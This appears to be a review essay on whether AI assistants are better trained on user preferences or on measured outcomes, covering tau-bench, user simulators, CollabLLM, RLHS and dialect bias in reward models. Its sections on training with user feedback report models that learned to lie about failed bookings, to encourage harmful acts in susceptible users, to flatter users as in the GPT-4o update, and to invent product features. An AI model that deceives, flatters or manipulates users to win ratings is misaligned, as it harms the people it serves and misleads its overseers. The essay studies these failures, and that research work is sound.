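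Quick feedback helps people judge an aid only if it lets them compare it with the alternative. The flashcard students found out within minutes whether they remembered a word, but they had already rated the aid, and they never learned how they would have done with the other one. METR's developers knew how long each task took, but not how long it would have taken under the other condition. Knowing the results of a fair comparison may make people more cautious. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR weakly favours the view that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, though it may also have made them too pessimistic.

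Being able to check results helps when checking is easy and catches the errors that matter. Programmers who had a minute with a suggestion kept more of the code from the models that saved them time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could also run programs, but their simple tests missed the faults that training had left in. Someone who gets advice about a quarrel may have nothing to check for weeks, and the other person, whose reaction would show whether the advice was good, isn't part of the conversation.

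An experiment could separate these conditions by asking the same people to judge an answer before they use it, just after they use it, and once they know the result. Some of them would also see how a similar group did with the alternative. If people's later choices improved only when they saw this comparison, developers would learn little by collecting ratings sooner or from more experienced users.

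## When preference and outcome disagree, which should an assistant follow?

An assistant should follow the user's goal over their choice of answer if it knows the goal and has good evidence about which answer serves it. Otherwise, the user's choice is usually the safer guide, because neither the developer nor the model is likely to know better. Outcomes can be hard to judge even in customer service, where each task seems to have one correct result. Users often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score about whether the agent had succeeded.

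### The argument for following outcomes

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People ask for an answer because they want to reach a goal.
2. They often misjudge which answer will get them there.
3. So their goal should guide the assistant, not their choice of answer.

The first premise is true of someone who asks how to unblock a sink. It's less true of someone who asks for a bedtime story or a crossword hint, because enjoying the answer is the point. People also have several goals at once, and their choice doesn't show how they weighed them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a preference ranks two options without giving the reasons, so a vote for the slower of two methods isn't necessarily a mistake.

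Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people can usually weigh values such as correctness and length against each other in narrow tasks like maths homework. Other choices may have no best answer. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. An assistant that measured only income would confidently favour one option even if neither is better.

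Planorama supports the second premise, since its participants' votes poorly predicted which plan helped. Balepur and colleagues connect this result to research by the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson on miswanting, which means wanting something and then not liking it. But that research is about how people predict they will feel, whereas Planorama measured speed and accuracy. If people mispredict their feelings, the obvious remedy is to ask them again afterwards. Miswanting is therefore a reason to distrust choices made in advance, but it doesn't show that a test score should replace them.

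The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the assistant or its developer can judge better than the user. In Planorama, GPT-4o's judgements were hardly more reliable than people's. Even if an assistant does know better, it can, for example, tell a student that the longer of two explanations teaches more and let her decide.

### Three views of preference and welfare

Philosophers use "well-being" or "welfare" for what is ultimately good for a person, not just useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonist theories explain it in terms of pleasure, and desire theories explain it in terms of getting what one wants. Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

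*A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) defends the view that how well someone's life goes depends entirely on whether their desires are fulfilled or frustrated. A vote for an answer expresses only one of a person's many desires, so this view doesn't by itself justify training assistants on votes. On standard versions of the theory, a desire is fulfilled if the thing wanted happens, even if the person never finds out (Heathwood, 2015, *Desire-Fulfilment theory*). A student who wants to pass Friday's test can therefore be worse off, by the standard of her own desires, with the explanation she voted for.

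Heathwood also describes two ways to assess a whole life. One is to add up every fulfilled and frustrated desire, and the other is to consider which life the person most wants to lead. The results can differ, because someone may prefer a life in which they satisfy fewer desires. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* recounts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows what is wrong with simply adding. A drug is cheap and easy to get, and it gives no pleasure, but withdrawal is very painful. An addict fulfils a strong desire with every dose, yet addiction doesn't seem to make her life better. By the same reasoning, an assistant that made people depend on it and then met their requests could satisfy a great many users without benefiting them.

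One repair is to count only informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends a theory in which welfare consists of satisfying such preferences. On this view, a Planorama voter's real preference is the one she would have after seeing how well both plans worked. But nobody can observe that preference directly, so a developer has to estimate it and may end up describing what the developer would want.

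Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution, because information doesn't correct every preference that seems bad for a person. They cite the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. Suppose a non-native speaker of English is so used to being misunderstood that she rates a barely adequate answer five out of five. She gives that rating because she has learned to expect little, not because she is wrong about any fact. A developer who compared satisfaction between groups would then miss that she was poorly served.

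The third view treats preferences as evidence. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) argues that the best reason for policy to respond to people's preferences is that they are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit them. When preferences aren't good evidence, there is little reason to satisfy them. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) note that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

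A reply, *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015), objects that someone still has to show that people's preferences are reliable enough to be good evidence. For AI assistants, experiments can test this one type of task at a time, which makes the evidence view the most useful of the three for a developer. On this view, votes can be good evidence that a plan is plainly wrong but poor evidence about which of two sensible plans is better. The developer also doesn't have to settle what welfare is, but still needs some outcome to test the votes against.

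### What a measured outcome leaves out

That outcome may leave out things the person cares about. An agent might get a customer a refund by making her prove three times that she isn't lying, and a record of the refund wouldn't show the insult. A man who fills in a benefits form with an assistant's help may care about doing it himself, even if it takes twice as long. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that help is hard to define in subjective tasks and suggest involving experts, such as educators when the goal is learning.

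Developers could respond by measuring more, for example effort as well as speed, or knowledge a month later as well as today. But someone then has to decide how to weigh an hour of effort against a better mark, and an expert in teaching has no special authority on how a particular student should spend her evening. That decision therefore still depends on the student's preferences, but now on her preferences about goals. People are usually a better authority on their goals than on which of two unfamiliar answers will achieve them. Adapted preferences are the main exception, since a person can learn to aim too low as well as to accept too little.

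### Is it paternalistic to choose for the user?

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. Balepur and colleagues concede that optimising only for help risks an "eat your veggies" effect, where answers are good for users but unpleasant, and suggest adapting helpful answers to the user's taste. This works when a developer can make an answer more pleasant without making it less helpful, but not when people dislike the helpful part itself, as may happen when someone needs to hear that they owe a friend an apology.

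The votes used in training usually come from people other than the user, so training on them doesn't leave the choice to her, contrary to the objection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that these raters typically judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not whether they would want it themselves. A model trained this way gives the user what other people considered a good answer. Training on outcomes also determines in advance what kind of answer she will get, so neither method defers to her.

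Paternalism is a more serious charge within a conversation, such as when a user asks for a short answer and the assistant gives her a long one because it would teach her more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers train assistants to meet an agreed standard of good assistance instead of matching preferences. They describe a good assistant as one that doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants. It helps people make informed decisions without pretending that hard choices have obvious answers, and it respects other people's interests.

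They also write that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. That could still allow paternalism, because the assistant has to infer those values and may be wrong. A reasonable safeguard is for the assistant to state its concern once and then do as the user asks, unless that would harm someone else. It could still disagree with a user who wants to hear that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault.

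### The same letter for two people

Suppose Ana and Tuan, who both speak English as a second language, each paste in a draft letter to a landlord about broken heating and write "Please fix my letter". Their drafts contain the same mistakes. Ana's flat is cold and she wants to send the letter tonight. Tuan's heating will be repaired tomorrow, but he has to write letters like this at work and wants to learn how.

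Ana needs a finished letter, and perhaps a summary in her first language so she can check what she is signing. Tuan needs the assistant to point out two or three mistakes he keeps making, explain them, and let him rewrite the letter. For Ana, the outcomes to measure are whether the letter says what she meant and whether the landlord acts on it. For Tuan, the outcome is how well he writes the next letter without help.

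If a developer showed both answers to 100 people, 80 with Ana's goal and 20 with Tuan's, the finished letter would probably win easily. It might even get Tuan's vote, because it looks more impressive than a list of corrections. A model trained on those votes would serve the 80 and fail the 20. Replacing preferences with outcomes doesn't solve this if the same outcome is used for everyone. A model trained to maximise what people learned would help Tuan, but Ana would be left correcting verb endings while her flat stayed cold.

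The assistant can't tell Ana and Tuan apart by their English, and assuming that someone who makes mistakes wants a lesson would be stereotyping. It could ask, "Shall I finish this, or help you improve it yourself?" Asking adds a turn, which is a minor inconvenience here but would be irritating before every request. The assistant could instead finish the letter and offer to explain the changes. That suits Ana, but it shows Tuan the solution he wanted to work out himself. Remembering Tuan's answer to the question would help next time, as long as the assistant lets him change his mind when he is in a hurry.

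### Who was right about the τ-bench conversations?

After each of the 495 conversations in their τ-bench study, Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked the person who had played the customer whether the agent had completed the task. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic score marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes.

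Given the agent's overall success rate of 63.6%, participants were satisfied that the task was done in about 127 of 180 failed conversations (71%), but not in about 104 of 315 passed ones. They were therefore satisfied in at most 67% of the passed conversations, slightly less than in the failed ones. They also rated the two groups nearly the same for efficiency and overall performance. *Counsel* (2026), which uses τ-bench to study how well AI judges evaluate agents, describes the score as an objective measure of whether the agent fulfilled the user's request, but that is hard to accept given the participants' answers.

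It doesn't follow that the participants were right. A disagreement can arise in several ways:

| What happened | Automatic score | Customer's answer | Who is right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The refund went to the wrong card, and the customer didn't notice | Fail | Completed | The score |
| The customer accepted another solution that the policy allows | Fail | Completed | The customer |
| The agent ignored a request that it should have refused and explained | Pass | Failed | The customer |
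| The agent correctly refused and explained why | Pass | Not completed, because of policy | Both |

The disagreement in the last row is only apparent. Participants in the survey could answer "No" because of a policy issue that the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of those conversations received a passing score. The study doesn't report how many of the 33% were refusals like this.

However, some passes are undeserved. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. In some tasks, the customer requests something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing therefore passes, though a customer who got no reply would rightly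 call that a failure.

Some of the failures come from problems with the answer key. *PolicyBank* (2026) reports that audits found answers that contradict τ-bench's policy documents. In other cases, the policy has more than one reasonable reading. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found this ambiguity in seven of the 50 airline tasks in the successor test, τ²-bench, and in none of its 114 retail tasks. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin, and upgraded tickets can be changed. The policy doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade in order to change the flight. When Sierra revised the tasks, it allowed this in one and refused it in another, without clarifying the policy.

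GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its runs on the seven ambiguous tasks and 64.5% on the other airline tasks. The first figure comes from only 28 runs, but it suggests that ambiguity can substantially lower an agent's pass rate. Still, ambiguity can't explain most of the disagreement between the score and users. If the original airline tasks have the same seven ambiguities, those tasks account for 21 of the 495 conversations, and therefore at most 21 of the 127 that participants approved but the score marked as failures. Other errors in the answer key could explain more, since Sierra's revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks in some way.

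The flight example also shows that a customer's outcome can conflict with someone else's. A passenger who upgrades first in order to change the flight is better off, but the airline may have meant to prevent such changes. According to the Claude Opus 4.5 model card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model stopped using this route once the policy explicitly ruled out every path to a change. A company that wants its agent to put a rule ahead of the customer's wishes has to write the rule clearly enough for the agent to follow.

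The participants could also be wrong. They answered right after the conversation, before a real customer would have seen a bank statement, and may have taken the agent's word that it had sent the refund. Because their goals were assigned, someone who had forgotten half of the instruction could sincerely report success.

Researchers could check whether the customer or the score was right in each of the 127 conversations by comparing what the customer asked for, what the agent said it had done, and what it did in the database. If all three match and the policy allows the result, the customer was right, even if the result differs from the answer key, but the score was right if the agent reported a refund it never made, even if the customer was satisfied.

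## What do agents learn from simulated users and from user ratings?

Agents learn whatever earns them rewards in training, and this doesn't always help the people who use them later. In a test with 283 people, training an assistant with a role-playing simulator didn't make participants like it more, but they did prefer an assistant trained with a more human-like simulator. Training on user ratings also has risks. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and said that a new reward based on their ratings had probably contributed.

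### Why an easy customer is poor practice

Suppose an agent handles returns for customers who each have two recent orders. It can ask which order a customer means, or it can guess. If her first message names the order, the guess is always right, and otherwise it's right half the time. The agent earns 1 point for returning the right item and loses 0.1 for asking a question, because questions take up the customer's time. These are its average rewards:

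| Agent's habit | Simulated customers (90% name the order) | Real customers (40% name the order) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Always ask | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ask only if the order is missing | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With the simulated customers, the agent earns more by never asking than by always asking. Asking only when necessary is best with both simulated and real customers, but the agent has little reason to learn this from the simulated ones. With them, asking only when necessary earns 0.04 points more than never asking, compared with 0.24 points more with real customers, and only one simulated conversation in ten gives the agent any practice at it.

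A patient simulated customer causes the opposite problem. If nothing in training discourages questions, the agent can learn to ask everyone about everything. If the reward is the customer's rating, an easily pleased customer may give the top score to an agent that says a refund is on its way, whether or not the agent has issued it.

### One assistant, four training partners

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulator. All four simulators started from the same model. Three role-played a user with a goal taken from a real WildChat conversation. The simplest had only the goal and general instructions, another started with a real user's opening message, and another had a persona prompt, such as one asking it to be impatient. The researchers trained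 the fourth on messages from real WildChat users.

Each training conversation lasted up to five turns. Two language models then scored the assistant from 0 to 10. These models could see the user's goal, but the assistant had to work it out.

The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations from WildChat that they had kept out of training. The assistant writes the last reply, and language models check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

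| Training partner | Requirements met | Wins against the original assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with a persona prompt | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Simulator trained on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Assistants trained with more human-like user simulators performed better. The differences were largest in open-ended work such as creative writing, while in maths and coding there was no significant difference between the simplest simulator and the most human-like one. WildBench may favour the fourth simulator, though, because the benchmark and that simulator's training data both come from WildChat.

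The study with people doesn't have this problem. Participants from Prolific worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. They chose the assistant trained with the most human-like simulator over the original 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the simplest role-play 57.3% of the time. They chose the assistant trained with role-play over the original 50.6% of the time. The 95% interval for that result, 46.5% to 54.9%, includes 50%, so any improvement was too small to detect.

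The participants didn't try the assistants trained with the two better role-playing simulators. Their choices were also stated preferences. For instance, one participant liked the bold headings, which may not have improved the text.

One assistant was trained with the simplest role-playing simulator and another with the most human-like simulator. They scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100 when the simplest simulator played the user, but 73.0 and 82.8 with a new simulator trained on WildChat conversations from a different period. Testing each assistant only with the simulator it was trained with would have hidden this gap.

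Larger role-playing simulators didn't produce significantly better assistants. But when Suh and colleagues trained simulators on real users' messages, using a larger model raised the resulting assistant's win rate against the original from 68.4% to 75.0%. A larger model can evidently learn more from real messages.

### A role-playing simulator that worked

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had already trained a better assistant with a role-playing simulator, GPT-4o mini. Their method doesn't score a reply by how good it looks at the time. Software continues the conversation for a few turns with the simulated user and scores the result:

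reward = task success − length penalty + rating for engagement

The reply's reward is the average over several such continuations. In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes code that also removes common words, which the user didn't request, while the trained model asks about such details first. A language model that judges only the immediate reply prefers the code. Taking later turns into account reverses this preference, because the question leads to the right program.

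Wu and colleagues had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants. They report that their training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Participants took longer with an assistant that was only told to ask questions than with the original, and one complained that it kept repeating its questions. The study measured the time spent, but relied on participants to rate the quality of their own documents.

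The training taught the assistant to ask for clarification more often, but only partly taught it when to ask. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

The study by Suh and colleagues used a similar writing task, so it's surprising that their simplest role-playing simulator brought no detectable benefit. *CollabLLM* used a larger assistant and a forward-looking reward that penalised length, and either could explain the difference. It also didn't test a human-like simulator, which might have improved its assistant even more. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) mentions another success, UserRL, in which tests with real people confirmed the gains from simulated training. Role-play can therefore teach assistants useful habits, but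 developers can't assume that it has done so.

### Gains shown only in simulation

Newer studies have tried more difficult training partners, but without real users. Phan and colleagues trained a simulator on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits, such as refusing to clarify a request or gradually demanding more. They trained one agent with this simulator as the user and another with GPT-5.5. The first agent did better with all nine simulators that neither had trained with. This supports the finding about human-like partners, though simulators are too similar for the nine results to count as separate confirmations.

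Training with a less clear simulated user isn't enough by itself to make an agent better at handling unclear users. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly replaced sentences in the simulated user's replies with a note that they were inaudible. On retail tasks from τ²-bench, an agent trained with clear users succeeded 53.9% of the time with clear users and 41.2% of the time when about 40% of sentences were inaudible. An agent trained with inaudible sentences did no better in that condition (39.2%) and did worse with clear users (47.1%).

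In the returns example, the agent could see whether the order was missing. Bao and colleagues found that their agents were bad at this and marked as missing about half of the details they had already received. On a separate booking test, warning agents in the prompt that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a gap, but hardly changed their success rate.

Ordinary training also gives every turn the same credit, so a useful question gets as much as a pointless repeat of a failed search. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down what it still needed, then compared turns taken in the same situation across different attempts. On the booking test, this raised a small agent's success with unclear users from 72.0% to 76.8%. But three runs of the same set-up differed by up to 6.1 points, so the gain needs repeating. Lost sentences, which a customer can repeat when asked,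 are also only one kind of unclear message. Sometimes the customer doesn't know the missing information, such as an order number.

### Training on a thumbs-up

A simulated user can supply the reward as well as the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that assistants trained on the simulated user's satisfaction after each turn did better than those trained on a separate judge's scores. However, an earlier experiment shows that training on user ratings can go wrong when users are easily pleased by the wrong things.

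In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

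In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Users whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging them, while the others rewarded it for sound advice. Even when these susceptible users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them and still gave the others sound advice.

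An invented example shows why training leads there:

| Thumbs-up rate | Other users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound advice for everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A model that can tell the groups of users apart gets the highest ratings by treating them differently. The developer sees a small improvement in approval, and about one conversation in a random sample of 50 would be harmful. The same ability to adapt to the user would let an assistant correct one person's letter and teach another person to write.

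Standard safety measures only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the therapy chatbot's training data had little effect, even when they made up to three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

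Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and designed the susceptible ones to reward harmful replies. Their results therefore show how training on such ratings affects an agent, but not how many real people would give them.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Real users' ratings contributed to a well-known failure in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check.

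Before release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it trusted the positive results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user ratings are good. In its first statement, which a user reposted on OpenAI's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

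This is evidence from real use that a bad change can get good ratings, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including memory and the use of newer data, and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Researchers still disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy in general. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that part of the disagreement comes from how they measure it. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer after a user disagrees. But the same small drop in confidence will change the answer of a model that was 55% confident and not of one that was 95% confident. Training after the initial stage mostly changes how confident a model is in its answers, so it can change the test result without making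 the model much more or less responsive to the user.

### Ratings after the consequences

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that feedback collected during a conversation can mislead if the consequences come afterwards. One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *RLHS*, with a language model supplying both the consequences and the feedback.

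Their main experiment used a shop chatbot. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which of three products has it. Her result is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature. Otherwise it is

(price of the cheapest suitable product) / (price she paid)

If she pays $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800, her result is 0.8.

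The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation. It learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and in simulation its ratings rose while customers' results fell. They trained the other chatbot on ratings that a simulated customer gave after learning whether the purchase met her needs. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by lying, because that rating depends on what the customer expects. Lying helps less with the later rating, because by then she knows, for example, whether the television has 8K resolution.

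About 200 people then used the two chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (choosing to return the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were no help in telling a chatbot that usually helped from one that often misled people. This is some of the clearest evidence in the field that stated preferences can fail to match measured outcomes, because real people gave the ratings and made the choices. But they were shopping for assigned products in an imaginary shop, and the researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance.

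The method also suits a shop unusually well, because a table of product features determines whether the customer got what she needed. No such table exists for advice about a quarrel or a career. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated consequences can help even when they contain errors, because the chatbot can't influence them. That removes the reward for deceiving the customer, but if the simulation wrongly predicts how a friend will react to an apology, the chatbot would still be rewarded for bad advice.

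### Do reward models penalise dialects?

When a reward model supplies the ratings, any bias against a dialect could affect the trained model. But a penalty that applies equally to every answer has almost no effect in preference training, which compares answers to the same request. For example, if a reward model takes half a point off every answer to a request written in AAVE, the better answer keeps its lead.

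A bias in the reward model matters if it changes which answer scores higher. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers written in AAVE, the trained model will learn to avoid the dialect. If it more often scores the worse answer higher when a request is in AAVE, the trained model will get poorer feedback on those requests and may serve the people who write them less well.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found signs of both problems in 17 reward models. The researchers used rules to rewrite 1,843 requests and their answers in AAVE. On average, the models scored the worse answer higher about 26% of the time in AAVE and 22% in the original English. For example, when someone asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN if the exchange was in standard English, but did the reverse if it was in AAVE. All 17 models also scored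 standard English answers to AAVE requests higher than AAVE answers.

The loss of accuracy could be smaller in practice, because the researchers rewrote the answers as well as the requests, while assistants mostly answer in standard English. Rewriting by rule can also sound unnatural. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, six models significantly favoured standard English and nine favoured AAVE, though these texts came without a request. Replying in standard English isn't necessarily a disservice, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAVE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAVE as less desirable.

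Newer reward models don't show a consistent penalty for AAVE. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, had ten of them score the same correct answers to reasoning problems written in SAE or AAVE. Eight gave significantly different scores for the two dialects, but the differences were small and changed direction with the type of problem. Score differences between requests also matter less than those between answers. Language models used as judges may be biased against AAVE, since *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that they tended to give AAVE tweets lower scores for positive traits.

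The evidence on non-native English is less direct. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) found that a model trained to mark English test essays shifted the scores of East Asian writers downwards. Some of the shift may reflect real differences in quality, and an essay marker isn't a reward model. Reward models also don't always favour the dominant language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), they gave English the lowest scores of all the languages tested for the same content.

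A model could also learn to treat dialect speakers differently if their ratings differ from other people's. Yang could tell from the internal activity of nine language models whether a problem was in SAE or AAVE at least 99% of the time, so the models have the information they would need to do this. Williams and colleagues showed that models can learn to exploit much rarer differences between users during training. But Yang didn't train any models, so we don't know whether ordinary preference training teaches models to treat dialect speakers differently. To test this directly, researchers could train a model on ratings from both groups, then compare the quality of its answers to the same requests in each dialect before and after training.

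## How can simulators be improved, checked and corrected with human data?

Training a model on real users' messages makes it write more like a user, but simulators built this way have done poorly when other researchers tried them on different tasks. Tests of simulators also miss serious faults. A developer can still use simulation to estimate how often an agent succeeds with real people, by correcting the simulated success rate with a smaller number of human conversations, separately for each group of users.

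### Training a model to play the user

Most simulated users are assistant models instructed to act like a customer. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model for the role. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted, without the details, in each of about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat. Their model, UserLM-8B, learned to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation where the real user had.

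In the researchers' own tests, UserLM-8B varied its opening messages about as much as real users did, and it was far better than GPT-4o at ending a conversation at the right point. It also stayed in the user's role more often. In one test, the simulated user asked a quiz question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. UserLM-8B avoided answering 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o.

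Both models then simulated users who needed help with 65 maths and programming tasks. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8B. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no real users did these tasks, so we can't tell which score is closer to what the assistant would get with them. UserLM-8B passed on about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands of its own. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but a simulator that does so too much makes the assistant look worse than it is.

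UserLM-8B did less well in an outside test on τ-bench, where Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave it 62.0 on their index of similarity to people, below GPT-4o's 71.2 and the best simulator's 76.0. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. This is probably partly because it was trained with vague goals, whereas τ-bench's instructions are full of order numbers and fallbacks.

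Naous and colleagues also found that starting from a base model, trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, worked better than starting from a finished assistant. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) argues that much of the reported failure of simulated users comes from asking assistants to role-play at all. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary assistants beat UserLM-8B on τ-bench.

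### Beliefs, moods and habits

A model can copy how people write and still get wrong what they would say. To address this, *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe a person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating before writing as them. Another model scores how well each description fits the reply the real person wrote, and the simulator is trained with reinforcement learning to raise that score.

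HumanLM's replies matched real ones 16.3% better than the best alternative's, on average, across six kinds of text such as book reviews and news comments. For conversations with AI assistants, the kind closest to user simulation, the gain was only 4.3%, from 5.83 to 6.08 out of 100. UserLM-8B scored 2.47 on these conversations, but the comparison favours HumanLM because it was trained on this type of score.

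In another test, 111 people replied to a Reddit post and then compared their reply with three simulated ones. They judged HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own 41.4% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. On τ-bench, however, a version of HumanLM scored only 46.9 on the index used by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. Judging by its name, this version was probably trained on Reddit users' opinions about personal problems, which differ greatly from τ-bench tasks such as returning an air purifier.

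The newest approach improves the description the simulator works from, rather than the simulator itself. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had a small model describe a user's task and habits from a real conversation. A simulated user followed the description in a new conversation, and a judging model compared the two conversations and listed what the description had missed. The small model then revised the description. After training on these revisions, it could write the better version at the first attempt. For example, the trained model might note that a user adds requirements one at a time, where an untrained model might call the user "goal-oriented".

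On a scale from 1 to 10, similarity to the original user rose from 3.41 to 4.95, while descriptions by the much larger GPT-5.5 reached 3.90. This test is generous because each description came from the same conversation the simulator had to reproduce. A stricter test took 147 people with at least two conversations each and used one conversation to simulate the other. A description of the right person's habits worked only modestly better than a description of a random person's. Even the random person's habits helped a good deal, so part of the benefit comes from describing how users in general behave.

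No outside test of this method seems to have appeared since it was published in October, and the researchers didn't measure whether an agent succeeds as often with these simulated users as with real ones. The descriptions also carry a privacy risk. When asked which of four candidates was by the same person as a given conversation, GPT-5.4 mini chose correctly 44% of the time from the full text and 51% from the descriptions.

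None of the three methods has yet produced a simulator for a particular group of speakers. Naous and colleagues point out that non-native speakers phrase requests differently, and suggest training UserLM further on data from specific groups. Real conversations from each group are probably necessary, since giving a simulated customer an Indian or Kenyan name hardly changed how it wrote.

### Ten deliberate faults

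A developer also needs to know whether a test of simulators can detect a bad one. To check this, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted their ten faults in simulated users. They replayed real sessions with an ordinary simulated user and with a faulty one, keeping the opening message and the agent the same. A good test should give the faulty user a lower score.

| What the fault distorts | Faults |
| --- | --- |
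| Comparisons between agents | Favouring one agent; staying dissatisfied whatever the agent does |
| Behaviour across many users | Approving broken work; stopping too early; giving all requirements at the start |
| Resemblance to one particular user | A different goal; forgotten requirements; a different writing style; a different language; fixing the agent's code for it |

Two existing sets of tests, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, each detected six of the ten faults. A third, VISTA, detected five, and the index from the March τ-bench study detected none. All four missed favouritism, the fault that matters most to anyone using simulated users to choose between agents.

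Zhou, Hsu and colleagues instead propose checking simulators at three levels. The first check is whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users do. The second compares behaviour across all sessions, such as how often users report a bug or what share of the information they provide. The third checks, session by session, whether the simulated user kept the original person's goal, requirements and manner. Together, these checks detected all ten faults.

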